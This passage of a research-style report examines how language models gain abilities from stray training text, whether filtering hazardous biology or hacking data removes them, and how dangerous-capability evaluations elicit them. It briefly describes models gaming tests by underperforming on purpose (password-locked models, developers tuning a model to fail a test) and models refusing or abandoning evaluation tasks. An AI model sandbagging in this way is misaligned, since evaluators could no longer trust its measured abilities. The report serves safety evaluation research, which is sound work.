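| Into English, five examples | 1B | 8B | Forecast | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high-resource languages | 14.8 | 30.4 | 62 | 40.6 |
| 11 medium-resource languages | 5.7 | 21.4 | 53 | 40.0 |
| 29 low-resource languages | 0.8 | 6.6 | 18 | 35.4 |

The forecast is about 20 points too high for the languages the small models were best at and 17 points too low for the ones they could barely handle. Progress seems to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again, and two data points aren't enough to locate a language on such a curve. PaLM also trained on over seven times as much text as the small models, so the comparison doesn't fairly test extrapolation from model size alone. A forecaster with eight model sizes, as OpenAI had for GPT-3, could do much better, and Brinton and colleagues' regression suggests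 that measuring a model's skill in each language separately would also help.

The error for low-resource languages is more worrying for an auditor. An auditor who saw a 1B model score 0.3 on Bengali would have almost no reason to expect a larger model to score 35.4. The 43,046 pairs counted in the corpus would have been a warning. In this case, the counts were better evidence that the ability was possible, while small models were more useful for judging how strong it was once they had some of it.

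### When the ability would appear

Fu and colleagues used public checkpoints of BLOOM, which are versions saved during training, to see when it learned to translate. They measured its perplexity on human translations between English and five other languages (Chinese, Catalan, Panjabi, Igbo and Tswana). Translation improved sharply about a sixth of the way through training, then levelled off or improved slowly. The pattern was similar for the 560-million and 7.1-billion-parameter models, and in both directions for most languages. Perplexity was lower for languages with more text in the corpus, such as Chinese and Catalan, than for Igbo and Tswana.

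The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, can't by itself explain the surge. Developers raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it, and BLOOM's warm-up ended about a thousandth of the way through training, long before the surge.

The timing is much less exact than "a sixth" implies. For the smaller model, the graph's first two points are at 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and its last is at 650,000. For the larger one, the first two points are at 10,000 and 50,000 steps out of 325,000. The surge is the difference between the first two points, so it could have happened within a few hundred steps or over the whole interval.

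Gradual learning would also produce this pattern. Suppose the part of the perplexity that training can remove is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. It would fall to 32% of its value at 10,000 steps by step 100,000, and to 12% by step 650,000. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement over that period would therefore come by step 100,000. The measure is also not specific to translation, because perplexity on a Chinese translation falls as a model gets better at writing Chinese, even if the model ignores the English source.

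*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) also reports that ten of BLOOM's 40 public checkpoints form five pairs of identical files. At least one file in each pair must be mislabelled. For the 560-million-parameter model, the files for 10,000 and 500,000 steps are identical, and the surge starts at the 10,000-step checkpoint. The 10,000-step label is probably the correct one, because a nearly finished model would have translated much better and no surge would have appeared. For the 7.1-billion-parameter model, the identical files are those for 100,000 and 200,000 steps, both after the surge.

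Duplicate checkpoints also affect a newer paper, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which used eight checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM to study when the model begins to use the same internal parts for matching verbs to their subjects in different languages. The overlap between languages generally grew during training, rising sharply early on and then levelling off for some language pairs, and rising more gradually for others. But this model's files for 1,000 and 10,000 steps are identical, as are those for 250,000 and 300,000, so the curves must be flat at the start and at the end, whatever the model was doing. The general rise is probably real, but its exact shape is not reliable.

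Körner and colleagues had much better data, with 200 checkpoints. About 30% of the way through training, their model began to translate words it could not copy. That is about twice as late as in BLOOM, as a share of training, but the models, languages and measures all differ. BLOOM's developers also deliberately included some parallel text. There is no sign yet of a fixed point in training at which translation appears. If the random timing in the Pythia models also applies to translation, a forecast could give only a range.

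### Knowing what to search for

The imaginary auditor had the advantage of knowing to look for translations. OpenAI's researchers looked for French in their corpus only because GPT-2 had translated some. Briakou and colleagues built a search for translated sentences because they already knew PaLM could translate, and their search still missed word glosses. A corpus of 780 billion tokens contains examples of a huge number of tasks, and nobody has a list of them.

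An auditor without a list could read documents at random. If a fraction f of documents contains a certain kind of text, the chance of finding at least one in n documents is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and it takes about 3/f documents to make that chance 95%. Translations appeared in 0.34% of PaLM's instances, so reading about 900 would probably have been enough to find one. This is a few weeks' work for one person, and it requires no prior suspicion. But only about one instance in 150,000 contained a Bengali translation, and finding one of those would have taken around 450,000 instances. Random reading could have suggested that PaLM would translate, though not that it would translate Bengali.

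The reader would also have to recognise what a model could learn from the text. A doctoral thesis with an abstract in English and French looks like an ordinary thesis. The reader would see that it could help a model learn to translate only if they were already thinking about what the model has to learn to predict the second abstract.

Testing small models on a wide range of tasks avoids this difficulty, but someone still has to write the tests, and the 1B model's score of 0.3 on Bengali would have looked like a failure.

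A last option is to assume that a model may learn any task that people demonstrate in writing. This follows from the argument the OpenAI researchers made in 2019, and it would have put translation on a list of GPT-2's possible abilities before anyone tested the model. But the list would also have included summarising, arithmetic, chess and many other tasks, and nobody could have told from the list which ones GPT-2 would be able to do.

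## Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers do have a list of some abilities they don't want their models to have, such as giving serious help with making weapons or breaking into computers. One way to prevent these is data filtering, which removes related material from the corpus before training. The translation ablations are the same experiment, with bilingual text as the material removed.

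When models trained without the detected translations could still translate, researchers wanted to know whether they had learned from text the filter had missed or from general knowledge of the two languages. A developer who filters data has a different aim, which is to keep the model from giving dangerous help, so the filter would have failed in either case.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

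To build the filter, the researchers had Llama 3.3 extract technical terms from thousands of papers on hazardous biology. The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. Many of those documents were harmless, so a two-stage version passed all the matching documents to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and removed only those it flagged. Even the two-stage version added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

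Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the test's original questions, while random guessing among four options scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model sees each answer separately, and they compare the probabilities it gives them. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

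| Filter | Options shown together | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answers were scored separately, the strong filter brought the model down to guessing. When the model saw the options together, the filter removed only part of its advantage over guessing:

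(43.0 − 35.4) / (43.0 − 25) = 42%

Some of the remainder may reflect skill at taking multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this when attacks that altered the filtered models' internal states raised scores if the answer options were shown together, but not if each answer was scored separately. The differences in general ability are small, vary in direction, and probably mean little.

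Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing again gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model had scored 8.7 points above guessing and lost 2.9 of them. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. The results for mathematics were noisier. When they set the filter to remove more text, the model lost performance mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

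The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that filtering could not have lowered its score by many points. Chen and colleagues report the classifier's threshold but not the share of text it removed, so we can't compare their filter's efficiency with that of the others.

### Text that gets past the filter

Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. They compared five of them by F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged documents that are really harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

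F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, for the main search. They also tried having Claude check what the small model flagged, but this two-step filter failed, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

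Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem came from their test documents, which were written by language models and differ from real web pages. A high F1 score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work. The only convincing test is to train a model on the filtered text, which is also the most expensive test.

A filter can also fail because it keeps or removes whole documents. GPT-2 learned some French from quotations on English pages, even though a filter had removed the French pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this case as a reason to filter individual tokens instead. A token-level filter can remove a mention of food poisoning from an article on indoor farming and keep the rest.

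Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they removed medical content from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version of the filter, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the missing tokens.

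They measured the effect as wasted computation. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, C′. Then

slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, while removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The models had apparently learned a good deal from scattered medical sentences in otherwise unrelated pages. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same damage to knowledge of medicine.

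Even this filter got about 11% of its labels wrong on the researchers' own test. When they added random errors, the filter became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier removes more text can compensate, but this also removes more useful text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method designed to tolerate such mistakes. Text labelled as biology stays in the training data but can change only certain parameters, which developers can later remove. Biology text that the labels missed also tended to change mainly those parameters. In models trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than two versions of ordinary filtering did. A similar approach might have helped with the glosses that the translation filters missed.

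### Relearning and looking things up

As with translation, a low score may mean only that the test failed to elicit knowledge the model has. Further training can help check this, because a model with hidden knowledge should recover it quickly.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Other researchers had usually undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal response to hazardous text. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked most of the hazardous knowledge.

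A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained models of four sizes. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. They also tested a stronger method, suppression, which added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make some of the removed medical text less probable. The table shows how many millions of tokens each model needed to catch up.

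| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 |

With filtering alone, the largest model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 3,000 times as much text.

The most likely reason is that the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, layout and common phrases, without learning many of the medical facts it would need for a test of specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller and were trained on far less text. Their result suggests that how well a model predicts text about a subject can be a misleading measure of how much it knows about that subject. The perplexity tests of translation had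 the same problem.

With suppression, the largest model needed 20 times as many tokens for relearning, but the total was still two million, about 0.01% of its original training text. The method also damaged some other abilities slightly more than filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model, so stronger suppression doesn't explain the growth from row to row.

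Filtering gives no protection if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They had lost facts but could still read a biology paper and answer questions about it, much as models that had never learned Kalamang could use a grammar book.

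Circuit breaking did reduce the models' ability to use the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also put the abstract in the prompt. This limits what filtering can do for a model with a search tool, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool to find the information directly.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

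The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model and on a skill instead of a body of facts. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. According to Maier (2026), who summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks.

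Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. The practice tasks included security, so the ability was untargeted only in a loose sense. But Moonshot had apparently not planned for how strong it would become.

For the public release, Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept general programming data. It compared this model with a version trained on all the data, using an in-house test that requires exploiting real, recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores. The second column of the table gives the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, which correct for the limited room to improve near 100%.

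| | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| K3.1 Pro without the security data | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% | 2.25 |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered version still achieved 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3, or 73% in log-odds. Most of the increase in hacking skill therefore occurred without the data that Moonshot had identified as its source. Much of it probably came from general programming practice, though some security material may also have escaped the filter.

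According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. It was not trying to make the model harmless. The 9.5-point drop from filtering mattered by this standard because it moved K3.1 Pro from above to below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that Moonshot measured at 85.7%.

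The experiment also tested a milder kind of filtering than the others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about security in pretraining. The nearest equivalent in translation is further training a model with and without translations, where the model may also start with some ability to translate.

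### How the losses compare with translation

The translation filters lowered performance more per percentage point of text removed than the biology filter did. Removing half a percent of the training text lowered the five-shot score for translation into English by 10% in the 8B model trained on PaLM's corpus, or 20% per percentage point. O'Brien and colleagues' strong biology filter removed 8.42% of documents and reduced the model's advantage over guessing by between 42% and 100%, or between 5% and 12% per percentage point.

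These rates reflect the filters more than the abilities. The translation filter was fairly narrow, while the strong biology filter deleted any document with two suspicious terms. The two-stage version kept some of those documents and worked almost as well, so the strong filter must have deleted a lot of text that added nothing to the model's hazardous knowledge. The rate for hacking cannot be calculated because Moonshot has not published how much data it removed.

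General ability made up for the missing data to very different degrees. It seems to have barely helped on the biology questions when the answers were scored separately, but it may have provided most of the improvement in hacking. Translation fell in between, and the 8B model made up for much more of the loss in high-resource languages than the 1B model did.

### Whether filtering weakens with scale

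Removing the same bilingual text reduced translation ability less in the larger model, which is worrying for filtering. If the same were true of hazardous knowledge, filters that worked in experiments on small models would fail in the large models they are meant for.

In the experiments with medicine, filtering worked about as well or better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering raised their models' loss in predicting the correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 for the smallest model, 1.24 and 1.37 for the two in between, and 1.27 for the largest. The effect was therefore roughly constant over a ninefold range of sizes.

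A constant effect of filtering can look like a growing one when researchers measure it in computation. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss starts at 4.00 and falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computation, while filtering always adds 0.40 to the loss. When the unfiltered loss is 3.60, the filtered loss is 4.00, so filtering cancels a tenfold increase. After four more tenfold increases, the unfiltered loss is 2.36, and the same 0.40 cancels a roughly thirtyfold increase because additional computation now reduces the loss more slowly.

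The translation scores have the opposite problem. A model that already translates French well can gain only a few more BLEU points from extra translations, so the effect tends to shrink as the scores rise. The translation and medicine results may therefore disagree partly because they use different measures. Having both measures for the same models would help, but none of these studies provides them.

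The results on relearning are less reassuring. With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models needed only about 0.006% as much text as in their original training to catch up, and their largest needed about 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed proportionally less text. Relearning took about nine times as much training after token filtering as after document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's.

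All of these medical models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses or from a few more in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, and Moonshot compared filtered and unfiltered versions of only one very large model. So there is no direct evidence yet on whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow from the sizes researchers can afford to train repeatedly to the sizes companies release.

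### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

One possible explanation for the contrast between biology and hacking is that facts depend on particular documents. A model can't work out the result of an obscure laboratory experiment from general knowledge of biology. It has to read the result somewhere, and only a few documents may contain it. If a filter misses each relevant document independently with probability m, and k documents contain the fact, the chance that none gets through is

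(1 − m)ᵏ

If a filter misses 5% of the documents it should remove, a fact that appears in 10 of them has a 60% chance of disappearing completely. A fact that appears in 1,000 will almost certainly survive, with about 50 copies left.

Exploiting software flaws is close to ordinary programming, so the skill is more like the fact in 1,000 documents. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, run tests and correct its own mistakes. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs, so the data that Moonshot wanted to keep is full of examples. A filter could remove every text about hacking and still leave most of what the skill requires.

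This is a hypothesis, related to one that O'Brien and colleagues propose to explain why filtering toxic text has worked less well than filtering science. Other researchers had found that models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. They don't discuss hacking, but a skill built from many common parts would also be hard to filter out.

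On this hypothesis, translation falls between the two. Knowing that "grant" can be "Stipendium" in German is close to knowing a fact, and models trained without bilingual documents did worse on individual words than on whole sentences. But reading one language and writing fluently in another draws on all the text in both.

The evidence for the hypothesis is thin because the experiments differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot filtered it only in the later stages. O'Brien and colleagues' main test also required models to recall facts without help, whereas Moonshot gave its model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. Moonshot's test is closer to the one with the abstract in the prompt, on which the filtered biology models also did well.

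A fairer comparison would filter out both subjects from the start of training, in models of several sizes, and test each subject with and without reference material. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should greatly reduce recall of facts about particular software flaws, but have much less effect on a model's ability to find a new flaw in code it can read.

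## What the translation case implies for dangerous-capability evaluations

Filtering may leave much of a dangerous skill in place, so developers also test the finished model. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can seriously help someone cause grave harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. The result helps a developer decide whether to publish the model's weights, which requests to block and how closely to guard the model against theft. In an example protocol from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, the recommended level of protection depends on the score and on how fast it is rising.

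An evaluation can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model by overstating its abilities, or to release a dangerous one with weak safeguards by understating them. The translation case mainly illustrates the risk of understatement, because a standard prompt made PaLM look much weaker at translation than it was, and its developers did not know how much translated text it had been trained on.

### The argument from translation

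The argument has four premises:

1. A large pretraining corpus contains material that nobody has catalogued.
2. Material that makes up a fraction of a percent of the corpus can create a usable ability.
3. Default prompts can make an ability look weaker than it is.
4. Dangerous abilities resemble translation in these respects.

It concludes that evaluators should search the training data, put serious effort into elicitation, and not take a low score as proof that an ability is absent.

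The recommendation to search the data makes sense only if the first two premises also hold for dangerous abilities, while the advice about elicitation and low scores depends only on the third. Someone who thinks that stray text contributes little to a model's hacking ability can therefore reject the search and still accept the other advice.

### Stray text and small shares

PaLM is a clear case of the first premise. Its corpus contained thousands of apparent Bengali–English translation pairs, although Google's chief executive had said the model was trained on none.

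Whether a corpus is catalogued depends on what one wants to find in it, though. A developer may have recorded the source, language and quality of every document and still not know which ones contain translations. Searching for a particular kind of material also now takes little compute, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter for hazardous biology showed. Developers who don't know whether their corpus contains material on a hazard they already worry about have therefore largely chosen not to look. The premise that the corpus is uncatalogued is strongest for hazards nobody has thought of, and nobody can design a search for those.

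A tiny share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text, which makes the second premise less surprising. One thousandth of a percent of PaLM's 780 billion tokens is 7.8 million tokens, or about 80 short novels. How much a model learns about a subject probably depends more on the amount of text about it, and on how often the important points recur, than on that text's share of the corpus.

"Create" is also too strong a word. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, parallel documents making up 0.3% of the corpus restored most of the lost translation ability, but only in models also trained on tens of billions of tokens of ordinary text in both languages. A more accurate premise is that a small amount of text can complete an ability when a model has already learned most of what it needs from the rest of the corpus. This premise is also more useful to evaluators, because it suggests looking for subjects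 in which a model is already close to a dangerous ability. For example, a model might be a strong programmer and lack only some specialised knowledge of the system under attack.

### Prompts that hide an ability

The evidence for the third premise is good, and it isn't limited to translation. Briakou and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that fill-in-the-blank sentences written by hand understated how many facts a language model could recall, and that better-worded queries drew out more of them.

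But five examples in the prompt removed the difference between PaLM's default and native labels, so evaluators who routinely included examples would not have noticed the problem. Today's models are also trained to follow instructions and seldom need a hint about which language to write in. The premise matters for current evaluations only if these models have other failures of the same kind.

A model can score very low on a task it could do, according to METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024). It may refuse the task on ethical grounds, or wrongly state that it can't use the internet. It may do half of the work and suggest that someone else finish it, or submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of its token budget left. Sometimes the evaluators' own software causes the low score by cutting off the end of the instructions.

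Small faults matter more in long tasks, just as in translation a model that gets most words right rarely gets a long sentence entirely right. The table shows this effect for a task with 32 independent steps.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

If a better prompt or tool raised the success rate on each step from 90% to 98%, a model that almost always failed the task would complete it half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that failed, so this calculation is only a rough guide. It comes fairly close for The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average. With equally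 hard steps and no retries, a 30% completion rate would imply an average of about 18.

Counting completed steps gives partial credit, as BLEU does. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would have learned much less about a slightly weaker model that completed 15 steps every time but never finished.

### Whether dangerous abilities resemble translation

The fourth premise is the weakest. Translating a sentence is a short task, and a French sentence next to its English translation demonstrates it completely. PaLM's corpus contained millions of such pairs. Written accounts of a cyberattack usually leave out the failed attempts and many of the small decisions. Some laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and rarely write down. A corpus can therefore contain a lot about a dangerous subject without demonstrating the dangerous task from beginning to end.

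Some dangerous capabilities are also harder to grade than translation. A program can calculate a BLEU score in seconds, so researchers can compare many prompts on a thousand sentences. A program can also check whether a model has broken into a simulated computer. But judging a plan for making a weapon takes an expert, and the only conclusive test would be to carry out the plan, which no evaluator should do.

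Perhaps the most important difference is that developers now deliberately train models to write code and use tools, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted for improvement. It found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, which uses a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If targeted training explains this pattern, much of a current model's hacking ability is a by-product of training in programming, and stray text about hacking plays a smaller part.

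Supporters of the argument have a reply to each of these points, and some replies are better than others. Long tasks consist of short ones, such as recalling a fact, reading a manual or fixing a bug, and a model can learn many of these from stray text. As the table shows, a low score is also less informative when the task is long, which strengthens the case for careful elicitation.

The lack of an automatic score has a similar effect. If an expert has to grade every attempt, evaluators can try fewer prompts and are more likely to miss the one that works. The opposite error also becomes more likely, because a grader may give high marks to fluent instructions that would fail in practice.

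Reinforcement learning changes where evaluators should look, because developers write or buy the training tasks and can list them, and the list is much shorter than a pretraining corpus. But even a complete list of security material would have been a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still made most of its improvement in hacking when Moonshot removed security data. An evaluator would have had to suspect that ordinary programming tasks were enough to produce most of that improvement.

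The point about tacit knowledge has no good reply. If success depends on manual skill or on noticing that an experiment looks wrong, a model can answer every written question and still give a beginner limited help. Written tests may then overstate the danger, and the translation case gives no reason to expect that error.

The premise therefore holds fairly well for prompts. For data, it holds best when the danger comes from particular facts, such as obscure laboratory results, and poorly when it comes from multi-step skills that models learn through practice.

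### A direct test of hacking ability

In December 2026, AISI published a case in which evaluators established a dangerous ability without knowing its source. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Designers of earlier tests of this kind had planted a weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and its defences were much stronger than those of The Last Ones.

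The attack started from a computer with access to the network but no passwords for it. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had three separately controlled parts, for corporate systems, management and research. AISI gave the model only an objective, which was to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research part.

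Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

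Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of that result (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of both models as "Critical" by its own standard, and AISI judged that its results support that rating. This conclusion does not depend on what text or tasks OpenAI had used in training.

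The result is less informative about attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so ordinary users would not get the same help. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. On the other hand, better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

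GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also fairly good evidence, because the same test worked on the newer models. It means that the older model probably could not break into this network under these conditions, but a model can score zero on a very hard test and still have considerable hacking ability. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) on another test, while GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

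AISI also misjudged how long the test would remain useful. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models beat it the first time they tried. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. The test can still separate two successful models by time and cost, but passing it no longer distinguishes the strongest models from other strong ones.

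### Running out of tasks that models fail

To show that a model lacks an ability, evaluators need tasks that it fails, and these are getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

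These measurements require people to do the same tasks, which takes many hours of skilled work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current rate, time horizons would pass 32 hours in about a month. In a year they would be ten times as long as now, and an equivalent set of 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours of human work.

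Models still do badly on some tasks that call for judgement, but those tasks are hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

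These low scores raise the same problem as PaLM's. The models may lack judgement, or a different prompt might have produced a useful design. Trying 20 more prompts would be easy for a translation task, but here the staff would have to assess every new design. The evaluations where elicitation takes the most work are therefore also the ones where models still appear weak.

### METR's advice on elicitation

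METR's guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, not just what it does as delivered. METR gives three reasons. Someone may fine-tune a model after stealing it or downloading its weights. If the model is widely available, its users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators did not. And a developer could adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability intact.

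Evaluators should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best software available for working through long tasks. They then practise on one set of tasks, the development set, and keep a separate test set for the final score. METR divides the failures that remain into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals and software bugs belong here.
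- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, for example because the model misunderstands a technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry may make more mistakes.

Evaluators have to correct every spurious failure, even during the final test. They can repair the fault and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures on the development set, but any in the final test count against the model.

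Under METR's rules, PaLM's tendency to answer in English would be a spurious failure, because anyone can spot it without knowing the other language well, the error always takes the same form, and one change to the prompt fixes it almost everywhere. An evaluator of PaLM's Arabic would therefore have set aside the score of 20 from the default label and reported something closer to 50. Translating "grant" into German as the vaguer "support" would be a real failure.

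The classification is not always so easy. METR warns that its method may underestimate a model if evaluators mistake a fixable failure for a real one, and overestimate it if they are too generous. The method also takes a lot of work, though METR hopes a small, experienced team could manage it within a month. When METR published the guidelines in 2024, it had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

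The guidelines recommend removing solutions to the test tasks from the training data, so that a model can't score well from memory and lead evaluators to overestimate it. They do not require a search of the data for material that could teach a dangerous ability. Such a search, like the one that revealed the translations in PaLM's training data, could help evaluators avoid underestimating a model by showing them which abilities to test and how the training text presents them.

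### How much a low score means

METR also recommends testing the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known. One option is a password-locked model, which is trained to perform below its ability unless the prompt contains a password. A good evaluation should find the model's full ability without the password.

This kind of check helps to estimate how often an evaluation misses an ability. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and m the probability that the evaluation misses an ability that exists. If the evaluation never finds an ability that isn't there, the probability that the model has it after a low score is

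hm / (hm + 1 − h)

Suppose h, the probability before testing that the model has the ability, is 50%. If the evaluation misses half of all existing abilities, a low score reduces that probability only to 33%. If it misses one in ten, the probability falls to 9%, and if it misses one in a hundred, it falls to 1%.

A low score after careful elicitation can make an ability unlikely, so the original argument's advice never to infer absence from a low score is too strong. But the estimate of m is uncertain, because abilities that evaluators know how to hide may be easier to find than the ones they don't know about. METR accepts that evaluators can't rule out every untried method, and asks them to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

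### An example evaluation plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can find and exploit flaws in the small computers that control pumps and factory machines. These computers often run programs written in specialised languages that few people use, so the model may be in a similar position to PaLM with Bengali. It may have strong general skills but have seen relatively few examples of such programs.

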